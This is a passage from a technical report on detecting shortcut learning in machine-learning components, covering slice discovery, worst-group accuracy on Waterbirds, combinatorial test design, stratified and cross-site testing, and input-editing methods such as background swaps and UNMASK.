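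1. Convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model trained on images and their captions. Images with similar content get similar numbers, and so do phrases that describe them.
2. Fit a statistical model that sorts the images into clusters by embedding, correct label and the component's answer, all at once. An adjustable weight sets how much the labels and answers count relative to the content, so that a cluster tends to hold similar images on which the component makes the same kind of mistake.
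3. Average the embeddings in each cluster, subtract the average for the cluster's most common class, and report the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known group on which a model did badly. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, and no earlier method exceeded 23%. The first name it suggested was the right one or a synonym for 41% of the photograph groups that arose from a correlation.

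On those same groups, however, a much cruder method found the images more accurately. It sorts examples only by correct label and answer given, so all bears classified as dogs form one group. The invented snow rule suggests why this can work. It classifies exactly the 25 bears without snow as dogs, so sorting by type of mistake isolates them perfectly. The tester still has to notice that all 25 photographs lack snow, and an absence is easy to miss. Eyuboglu and colleagues make the same point about collapsed lungs, where models do badly on patients without a chest drain and a missing drain is hard to spot in the image.

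Newer comparisons have not settled how well these methods work. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces a rival to Domino, notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that real error slices have no known right answer to compare with. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used four data sets with known problem groups: birds on unusual backgrounds, faces with unusual hair or make-up, pets in unusual places, and handwritten digits with an unusual colour or a rare combination. For each group, it took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table gives the average share for ordinary neural networks.

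| Method | Birds | Faces | Pets | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Clustering by content alone | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Even these figures overstate how well the methods would work for a tester, because the researchers used the known groups to pick the best cluster, and a tester wouldn't know the groups in advance. For the birds, about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's best clusters belonged to the known groups, but only 5% of all the images in those clusters did.

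Konforti and colleagues' method scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on the same data. It requires a network that first predicts a list of named concepts and then derives its answer from them. In all four data sets, the list already included the known cue, such as the background behind the birds. The method can therefore pick out a spurious cue from the listed concepts, but somebody has to include that cue in the list first. Zhang et al. (2025) add in *GH-ESD* that existing benchmarks mostly concern whole-image classification with simplified correlations. These benchmarks provide little information about object detectors, whose failures can depend on the relative positions of objects.

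A cluster becomes useful when a person can describe the failure it reveals, but people are often misled. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images on which an object detector had done badly. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where the detector fails, and the researchers tested each one on up to 40 matching images. People who saw clusters from Domino or a similar tool were right more often than people who saw a random selection of errors. But the number of images in a cluster that fitted a hypothesis did not predict whether it was correct, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same cluster.

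The algorithm chose the images partly because the detector failed on them, so twenty missed stop signs, all in snow, don't show that snow is the problem. The detector may have found hundreds of other stop signs in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore describes a tool that collects all the examples fitting a description, including those the model got right.

A tester should also use fresh data for this check. Among 100 harmless groups tested at the 5% level, about five will look like problems by chance, and a search algorithm reports the worst groups it can find. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of candidates that need separate validation. Some real slices are also unrelated to shortcuts, since a component may do badly on a group that is rare or has wrong labels.

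Slice discovery finds less as the cue follows the label more closely, and it fails completely when the shortcut causes no errors in the available data. If snow appeared behind 99.9% of the bears and 0.1% of the dogs, the snow rule would make about one mistake in 1,000 photographs, too few to form a cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security. Testers can find candidates without needing errors by clustering attribution maps, which score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. In the UNMASK method, a machine proposes the cues.

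### From an available cue to a used one

Wherever a candidate correlation came from, the tester still has to check whether the component relies on it. Examining the training data is not enough, because models trained on the same examples can learn different rules. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained sentence-rating models on identical data and found that they relied on gender to very different degrees.

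Finding a cue inside a trained network also doesn't show that the network relies on it. Drenkow and colleagues took networks trained to classify skin lesions and tested whether a simple added layer could predict other attributes from their internal features. The layer predicted the patient's sex fairly well, with an F1 of 0.77, although sex is almost useless for predicting malignancy in that data set. The networks were first trained on everyday photographs, so their features may have contained a lot of information that they didn't use to classify lesions.

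Errors are more direct evidence, but they too need a comparison. In the bird data, Konforti and colleagues found that their model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so the background did not decide every answer. They trace one cluster of mistakes to a combination of cues. The model misclassified these birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, as are nearly all of those pictured with a lake behind them. A model with 80% accuracy could still rely substantially on the background. To find out, a tester would need to know how accurate the model is on land birds on land, and preferably whether its answer changes when the same bird is shown against a different background.

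The news detectors did rely on the publisher's style. The simple model's score is determined by the weight on each word, so the weights on "said" and "video" show the rule it used. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and tested both models on subjects missing from their training data. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the simple model and from 1.0000 to 0.8711 for DistilBERT, which had done better on the ordinary test. Testing on later articles barely changed either model's results, presumably because the publishers' styles had not changed.

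On 1,267 test statements from LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, both models did worse than a rule that calls everything real. (The statements average 18 words against about 415 for the articles, so the change of length may explain part of that failure.)

No held-out test on the original news collection could have shown whether the high scores came from detecting falsehood or from recognizing publishers. No publisher in it contributed both real and fake articles, so either method would give the same answers. The bear data would have the same defect if every bear stood in snow and no dog did. An audit would rank snow at the top if somebody had recorded it, but no photograph in the data would show whether a component was using the bear or the snow. Verma suggests building news collections that include both true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by including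 articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected.

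## How can test data be collected so that the cue no longer predicts the label?

Verma proposes collecting true and false news articles from the same publisher. A tester can apply the same idea to the bear detector by collecting equal numbers of bears in snow, bears without snow, dogs in snow and dogs without snow. Snow then no longer predicts the animal, so the snow rule scores 50%, while the shape component still scores about 95%.

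Testers can also keep groups of unequal size and report each group's accuracy separately. The lowest is called the worst-group accuracy. Either way, somebody has to record both the cue and the animal for every test image so that testers can sort the images into groups.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. In the training set, most water birds are on water and most land birds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, according to *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022). *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the size of the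 test set as 5,794 images.

After standard training, a ResNet-50 classifier had an average accuracy of 97.3% on data with the same mix as the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so computing group accuracies on those images would not have revealed the problem. In a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the average accuracy was 94.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

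Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. They also tried to stop the networks from fitting the training images perfectly, either by strongly penalising large weights or by ending training early. The table gives the test results on Waterbirds.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
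| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, ended early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, ended early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The averages are all within about four points of one another. A developer who saw only the averages would have little reason to prefer the last network to the third, even though one of them fails on almost every image in its worst group.

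Scores on Waterbirds have since risen, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists several methods near or above 90% on the worst group. But those scores depend on which birds are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests with a moderately different mix of species in the smallest group. Most existing methods did noticeably worse, and the worst-group accuracy of PDE, which had done very well on the original data, fell by about 34.7%. A group defined by one label and one cue can still contain easy and hard cases, so its accuracy holds only for the mix that the tester collected.

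A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that the model relies on the cue, because the worst group may be harder to recognise for another reason. Bears without snow, for example, might be hard to recognise because they stand in dark forest. To check this, the tester would need to compare them with bears in equally dark forest with snow, which means controlling for darkness as well as snow.

A balanced test set also changes what the overall score means. To estimate accuracy in use, the tester has to weight each group's accuracy $a_g$ by the share $w_g$ of cases that it makes up in the operational domain:

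$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g.$$

With the shares from the original bear photographs, the snow rule's group accuracies of 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% give 95% again.

### How many images does each group need?

The original bear test has only 25 bears without snow. If a component recognises 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group runs from about 80% to almost 100%. To estimate an accuracy of about $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

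$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent images. For 95% accuracy and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 456, or about 460 with a little to spare. All four groups together would need 1,840 images. (A tester who wants to bound a rare failure would use the $3/n$ rule instead.)

If 5% of bear photographs lack snow, a tester who collects them without regard to background needs over 9,000 to get 460 without snow. Photographs of dogs in snow are also rare. Seeking out the rare groups, for example by photographing bears in summer, takes much less work.

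The extra photographs can introduce their own accidental pattern. Suppose all the photographs of bears without snow come from a zoo, and no other photographs do. Snow no longer predicts the animal, but a zoo fence in the background always indicates a bear. A tester can avoid this by photographing both bears and dogs at every place and in every season used. If the zoo has no dogs, the tester cannot use the zoo photographs to tell whether the model is recognizing the bear or the fence, however many there are.

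Some groups need more precise estimates than others. The National Academies committee describes an approach in which engineers divide the operational domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and then verify performance in each one. Scenarios where mistakes do more harm need lower error rates and therefore larger tests. Estimating an accuracy of 99.5% to within 0.2 points takes about 4,800 images.

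### When the groups multiply

Testers usually suspect other cues besides snow. Suppose a tester lists ten factors with two values each, including the animal, snow, darkness and rain. They form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and collecting 460 images of each would require 471,040 images.

Smaller groups would make the worst-group accuracy misleading. If a component is exactly 95% accurate in all 1,024 groups and the test has 25 images of each, at least one group will probably contain six or more errors by chance alone, so the reported worst-group accuracy would be 76% or lower. As with slice discovery, the tester needs to test that group on fresh images before calling it a weakness.

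Software testers handle large numbers of combinations by covering only combinations of a few factors at a time. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) defines a covering array as a minimal list of test cases that includes every combination of values for any $t$ factors. For $t = 2$ and ten two-valued factors, six test cases are enough. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no, and a 0 under "Bear" means a dog.

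| Case | Bear | Snow | Dark | Rain | Distant | Partly hidden | Side view | Moving | Trees | Old camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
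| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. For example, case 4 is a bear without snow and case 5 is a dog with snow. But snow still predicts the animal, because the two columns agree in four of the six cases. Every other cue in the table also predicts the animal, directly or in reverse. A covering array includes every pair of values, but it does not remove the correlations.

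An orthogonal array removes correlations between pairs of factors, because every pair of values from two factors appears equally often. For ten two-valued factors, this takes twelve cases, with each pair in exactly three of them. Collecting 154 images for each case, or 1,848 in total, gives 462 images for every pair, including bears without snow. The six-case covering array would need 2,760 images for about the same precision, because some pairs appear in only one case.

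A test set in which every pair of factors is balanced can still contain a pattern among three factors. For example, it could contain equal numbers of bears in snow by day, bears without snow in the dark, dogs in snow in the dark, and dogs without snow by day. Neither snow nor darkness alone predicts the animal, but a component that outputs "bear" whenever exactly one of the two is present gets every image right without using any feature of the animal. The twelve-case array weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it. For any two cues, either this kind of rule or its opposite is right in eight of the twelve cases.

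Adding a second version of each case, with all ten values reversed, balances every set of three factors as well. The tester must then arrange 24 cases instead of twelve, but can take half as many images of each. Patterns among four or more factors may remain.

The evidence for testing only small combinations comes from conventional software. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which interactions among six or fewer inputs triggered most failures. It is unclear whether this holds for neural networks that take in whole images. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* warns that a fault may depend on more factors than the array covers, and notes that testers typically combine covering arrays with other techniques, such as random sampling.

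Some combinations also don't exist. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example with 36 possible test cases, of which only 34 satisfy the constraints. A covering array can often include the required pairs in other cases. But deleting a case from an orthogonal array destroys its balance, so a tester who cannot photograph one of the twelve combinations has to redesign the collection or accept some correlation.

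### Combinatorial coverage in machine learning

Testers can also apply these ideas to data they already have. Combinatorial coverage is the share of valid combinations of $t$ values that appear at least once in a data set. Ten two-valued factors have 180 possible pairs of values, so a data set that contains 171 of them has 95% coverage.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the measure to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and finds that testers can use it to select test sets that stress a model. The measure uses simple features of the inputs and outputs, so testers don't need access to the model's internals. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to compare two data sets by the combinations they cover. For the bear detector, this comparison could show that a new park's photographs include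 dogs in snow at night but the training photographs do not.

Other work applies the same technique to less familiar kinds of factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one tool that covers combinations of neuron activity and another that covers combinations of labels in images showing several objects. The first is of little direct help with shortcuts, because a combination of active neurons does not correspond to a named cue. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation*, a simulator for automated vehicles runs the cases from a covering array and then searches continuous settings for values that make the system fail.

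High coverage is weak evidence against a shortcut. The original 1,000 bear photographs contain all four combinations of animal and snow, so their coverage is 100%, even though snow predicts the animal 95% of the time. One example of a combination can be enough to expose a bug in conventional software, but a network learns from how often each combination occurs.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination appears in the training data and examined what happens when some combinations are much more common than others. In their pilot study, on one open data set with several classical algorithms, this imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always reduce it. Testers can therefore use the counts only as a guide to where to test.

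### Splitting existing data into strata

When new data are expensive, a tester can hold a cue constant by analysing one part, or stratum, of the existing data at a time. A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, led by researchers at the University of Warwick, used this method on networks that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. A biomarker here is a molecular property, such as a gene mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Predicting it from a routine image might save the cost and delay of a molecular test.

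The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Biomarkers often occur together. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene tend to accompany another biomarker, microsatellite instability (MSI), so a network can appear to detect BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that confusing the two "would misguide treatment selection".

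If every tumour in a test set has MSI, a network can't use MSI to predict the mutation. Researchers therefore measured performance within groups like this, for example only among tumours with MSI or only among breast cancers that pathologists had rated high-grade, meaning the tissue looks very abnormal. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially within these groups.

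This is strong evidence that the overall scores depended partly on the related features. Harder cases in one stratum would not explain lower scores in all of them. The researchers also used permutation tests, which shuffle values to break an association and measure what changes.

For some biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone scored around 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, and the networks improved on it by only about five percentage points. The comparison doesn't prove that the networks relied on grade, but it shows that grade alone is enough to reach most of their accuracy. The University of Warwick announcement still lists drug screening and triage among the networks' possible uses.

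A tester who splits the data this way can still miss the problem by looking only at accuracy. In the invented bear set, 475 of the 500 photographs with snow show bears, so the snow rule, which answers "bear" for all of them, is 95% accurate. Its AUC on those photographs, however, is only 0.5, which is chance level.

Stratification has the same limitation as Verma's news collection. If the two biomarkers always occurred together, there would be nothing to compare within a stratum.

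### Testing at a new site

A tester who cannot name the cue can try testing on data from elsewhere, where the cue may no longer predict the label. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that pneumonia detectors often did worse on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reported a similar failure in networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays.

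In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) ran the same kind of test on fake news and sarcasm detectors. The clearest result concerns two Urdu news datasets. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones tend to be short agency reports. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average roughly 160 to 170 words.

Haroon trained a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, separately on each collection and tested each trained model on both. On held-out articles from its own collection, the model trained on Ax-to-Grind had an F1 score of 0.929 and the one trained on Notri-Fact had 0.954. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind then labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles (99.7%) as fake, although only half of them are. The model trained on Notri-Fact did much better on Ax-to-Grind, with an F1 of 0.771. Haroon reports that such failures also occur in English news and in sarcasm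 detection.

Length is a plausible explanation for the collapse. Nearly every Notri-Fact article is long by the standards of real news in Ax-to-Grind, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would produce this result. But the collections also differ in topic and in the sources of their fake articles. Notri-Fact is mostly politics, while Ax-to-Grind has more cricket and entertainment. Haroon also tried cutting all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words, but both trained and tested on Ax-to-Grind. A more direct check would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles and count how many of the model's answers change.

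A tester cannot identify the cause of a drop in accuracy at a new site from the drop alone, because many things change at once. At a second hospital, the scanners, the patients, the share of patients who are sick and the doctors who supply the labels may all be different. If the tester has recorded which group each example belongs to, a simple calculation can narrow down the cause. Suppose the snow rule is tested in a park where half the bears and half the dogs are in snow. Weighting its old accuracy on each group by that group's new share gives a predicted accuracy of 50%. If it scores 50%, the new mix of groups is enough to explain the drop. If it scores 40%, something within the groups has changed as well, perhaps the appearance of the snow.

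If the score does not drop, the result is even harder to interpret. If bears at the second park are also usually in snow and dogs usually are not, the snow rule will score 95% there too. DeGrave and colleagues warned that in medicine, too, a shortcut may keep working at a new hospital.

Haroon's English collections could share a shortcut of this kind. One of them is ISOT, which Verma studied, and the other, WELFake, also takes some articles from Reuters. Haroon made sure that no article appears in both, but a detector could still recognise the same house style in different articles. Results from a new site are useful evidence against a particular shortcut only if the tester knows that the cue and the label are related differently there.

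### A separate team with its own data

A developer who collects test data the same way as the training data is likely to reproduce the same accidental correlations. The National Academies committee recommends that the verification and validation team be separate from the teams that set the requirements and build the component. That team should write its own data requirements and collect its own data. The committee adds that several teams could write requirements independently, and that close agreement among them would be an important sign that the requirements are valid.

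Having an independent team collect the test data is most useful for cues that nobody has identified. If the developers photographed bears only in winter and the independent team works all year, snow will no longer predict bears in the new data, even if neither team has thought about snow. The developers also cannot adjust the component to do well on test data they have never seen.

Two teams can still miss the same bias in their data. Both might use trail cameras that are easiest to reach in one season, or buy images from the same supplier. Agreement between them would then partly reflect that shared choice. The verification team should therefore write its own plan first, then compare how the two datasets were collected.

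Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, observe that current standards such as ISO 21448, which covers the safety of road vehicles, require data that approximate the real world but don't explain how to collect them. They propose a repeated process in which the tester chooses a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of conditions the data cover, and adds data until the set meets a target. The tester then checks whether the component does worse on the added data and uses the result to filter the additions, since data that expose failures are the most useful for finding defects.

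Sahu and Carlan tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks, and both did worse on the enlarged test sets. Lower scores are expected, because the process favours data on which the component fails. They show that the components have weaknesses, but not how often they would fail in use. To estimate that, a team needs a second sample chosen without regard to the component's answers. The lower scores don't identify a shortcut either, because the added images may simply be harder.

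### What is still missing

Some groups are too rare to collect even when a team seeks them out. Sahu and Carlan point out that a coverage tool might suggest a scene with sunshine, snow and a rainbow, and they recommend filtering suggestions by how likely each scene is and how hard it would be to obtain. This is sensible for a scene like that one, but in other rare scenes a failure could kill someone. The National Academies committee notes that developers often have to simulate rare but dangerous situations, which introduces a new difference between simulated and real data.

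The second gap is missing labels for the cues. Group accuracies, arrays and coverage all require a record of each factor as well as the label the component should predict. If nobody recorded fences, a test set with balanced snow, darkness and rain may still have a fence behind every bear. Similarly, G-AUDIT cannot rank an attribute that is missing from the metadata. Testers can assign unrecorded conditions at random if they control the scene, which is possible with dummy pedestrians on a test track but not with wild bears. For example, they can draw lots to decide which camera films which dummy. Chance associations then become less likely as the number of independent trials grows.

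Public data sets also exist for very few safety-critical applications, according to the National Academies research agenda. The committee calls for more of them, each divided into scenarios with an estimate of how severe the harm could be in each one (Research Gap 2), and for better tools to specify and collect the data that a component needs (Research Gap 1). Waterbirds divides its images into groups but doesn't rate the severity of errors in each group, and misclassifying a bird harms nobody. Researchers who develop their methods on it therefore get no practice in deciding which group's errors matter most.

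## Can editing the input reveal reliance on an irrelevant feature?

A tester who can't find enough bears without snow can take photographs of bears in snow and replace the snow with grass. This is the mutation test that the National Academies committee proposes. It produces matched pairs, and it works even if every bear in the data stands in snow, which would defeat any attempt to balance or split the existing photographs. (Software engineers usually mean something else by "mutation testing", namely altering a program to see whether its tests notice.)

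The test has five steps:

1. Choose a cue and the values to give it, such as snow and grass.
2. Draw inputs at random from the operational domain.
3. Alter the cue in each input and hold everything else as fixed as possible.
4. Check that the edit removed the cue and left the correct label unchanged.
5. Run the component on both versions, then record the flip rate and the direction of each flip.

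The direction of the flips helps to explain them. If a detector relies on snow as a sign of bears, replacing snow with grass should turn "bear" into "dog" and hardly ever the reverse. Flips in both directions suggest that the edit has made the pictures harder to recognise. Measuring accuracy alone can miss the problem because flips can cancel out. If an edit to 400 photographs makes 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although the flip rate is 15%.

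A cue can also matter without changing any answers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, therefore measure how far an edit lowers the score of the class that the network originally chose. With $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the image without the cue and $z_c$ for the score of that class, the effect is

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x').$$

Suppose a detector labels an image of a bear in snow "bear" with 99% confidence, but with only 60% confidence after the snow is removed. The label is the same, but without the snow, a little fog might be enough to change it.

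Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the edit failed to remove the cue, changed much of the remaining content or left conspicuous artefacts. This is sensible, but a tester who does the same needs to report how many pairs were discarded. If most of the discarded pairs show bears half buried in snow, the flip rate no longer reflects how the model handles those images.

### Testing without a correct answer

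Metamorphic testing checks the relation between two outputs, and software testers use it when they don't know the correct output. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.7 to fifteen decimal places, but does know that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. If a program gives different results for the two sides, it has a bug. Developers often choose machine learning for problems too complex to specify completely, and *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) lists metamorphic testing among the methods for testing systems that use machine learning.

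For the bear detector, the relation is that the same animal should get the same answer on snow and on grass. The tester doesn't need to know which animal it is, so unlabelled photographs from the park's cameras are enough. But passing doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a component that calls every animal a bear would also pass.

The relation is easiest to test when the tester can change the input gradually. *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) calls a variation definable if a tester can describe it explicitly, quantify it and control it systematically. Rotation is definable because a tester can turn an image one degree at a time. The tester may then find that a component works below 10 degrees but fails at larger angles, which an average over all angles would hide. Backgrounds are harder to define this way because no natural scale runs from snow to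 grass to sand. Testers can use another neural network to rank scenes by similarity, but the ranking then depends on that network. A flip rate for backgrounds therefore applies only to the ones the tester used.

### Replacing the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made the best-known data set of this kind, ImageNet-9, in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each. Software then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

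For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background could make a network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, and the first figure can only rise as a tester tries more backgrounds, so neither estimates how often a component would fail in use. They show that a component can have a low average flip rate even when a few backgrounds cause it to fail very often.

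Adding noise is a cruder edit. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) shows cases in which noise in the background hurt accurate models much more than noise on the object, although on average the models were more sensitive to the object. Adding noise doesn't require a replacement scene, but it obscures everything in the region, so it can't show which part of the background mattered.

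### Changing a few words

For text, people can make the edits by hand. Gardner and colleagues proposed doing this with contrast sets in 2020. A contrast set is a group of test examples made by changing an original slightly, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. For example, the hypothesis "The bear was brown" follows from the premise "The bear that chased the dog was brown." The hypothesis "The dog was brown" does not, although all its words appear in the premise. A component that answers "follows" whenever the two sentences share enough words will get the first hypothesis right and the second wrong.

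This test changes the label and keeps the cue, the reverse of a mutation test. A component that relies on the cue therefore gives the same answer when it should give a different one. The two tests complement each other, because the component that calls everything a bear passes every mutation test but fails when a dog replaces the bear.

Writing contrast sets takes a lot of human work. Rule-based templates are faster, but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe them as brittle.

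### Simulating or generating the scene

In a simulator, a tester can remove the snow and render the same scene again, with the same bear in the same pose. A good simulator would also remove the light that the snow reflects onto the bear's fur. That light remains when the bear is cut out of a snowy photograph and pasted onto another background, so simulation comes closer to what counterfactual invariance requires.

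Simulated images differ from real ones, so a component trained on photographs could do badly on a simulated test for that reason alone. One check is to recreate some real photographs in the simulator and see whether the component produces the same outputs for both versions.

Image generators can repaint part of a real photograph. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes four new backgrounds for each bird in Waterbirds: an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain and a forest floor. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a network to separate objects from backgrounds. The training needed only rough labels on a few hundred images. Their method then fills the hole left by the object and puts other objects into the completed scene.

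Both methods generate training data. Roder and Schweighofer report that theirs is very effective even when no training example breaks the correlation. Testers could use the same tools to generate examples of groups that nobody has collected. But they should avoid the tool that the developer used for training, because the component may have learned to ignore that tool's backgrounds without learning to ignore real ones.

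The four backgrounds for Waterbirds would be useful for testing whether a classifier relies on water. If its answer changes between the ocean and the forest, it may be relying on water, but the presence of water can't explain a change between the ocean and the lake, since both have it. However, the instructions to the generator also vary the light. Only the lake is at sunrise, and only the forest has sunlight filtering through trees, so a change in the answer between those two could be a response to the light.

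Such side effects may be common. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), a generator edits faces to change a smile classifier's answer. The more tightly the researchers restricted the generator from altering spurious features, the less often the answer flipped. They conclude that shortcuts had caused many of the earlier flips. The decline doesn't show exactly how many, because tighter limits also leave the generator fewer ways to produce any flip. But if a generator can change any feature, a tester can't tell which one caused the flip.

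### Letting a machine propose the cues

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, automates every step for text, from finding a cue to testing whether a classifier relies on it. Their main experiment uses MNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it contradicts the premise, and neutral otherwise.

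GPT-4o, a large language model, read 5,000 of these pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 superficial patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 patterns.

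UNMASK then ran these patterns on all 5,000 pairs and tested whether each one was associated with a label. A pattern had to pass this test on a subset containing 70% of the pairs, after a correction for the number of tests, and again on the remaining 30%. Slice discovery also needs this kind of separate validation. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best scores.

The results so far concern only the data. To check whether a model used the patterns, UNMASK first applied a statistical screen to counter-examples, pairs where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If a model treats "no" as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without such words. In the bear example, the tester would compare how often the detector mistakes dogs for bears with and without snow.

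All ten patterns passed this screen for both models tested, BERT and a related model called RoBERTa. But the screen can't rule out other explanations. Pairs that contain "no" might be harder, just as dogs in snow might be harder to see.

UNMASK therefore went on to edit the text. GPT-4o rewrote each example to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The Python code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without knowing what it was supposed to be. If the edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. UNMASK then measured how much the edit changed the model's probability for the pattern's usual label, $y$:

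$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

A pattern counted as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six did for RoBERTa, and the results were the same for all three training seeds. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the usual label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

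| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean change, BERT | Used by BERT? | Used by RoBERTa? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
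| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | No | No |

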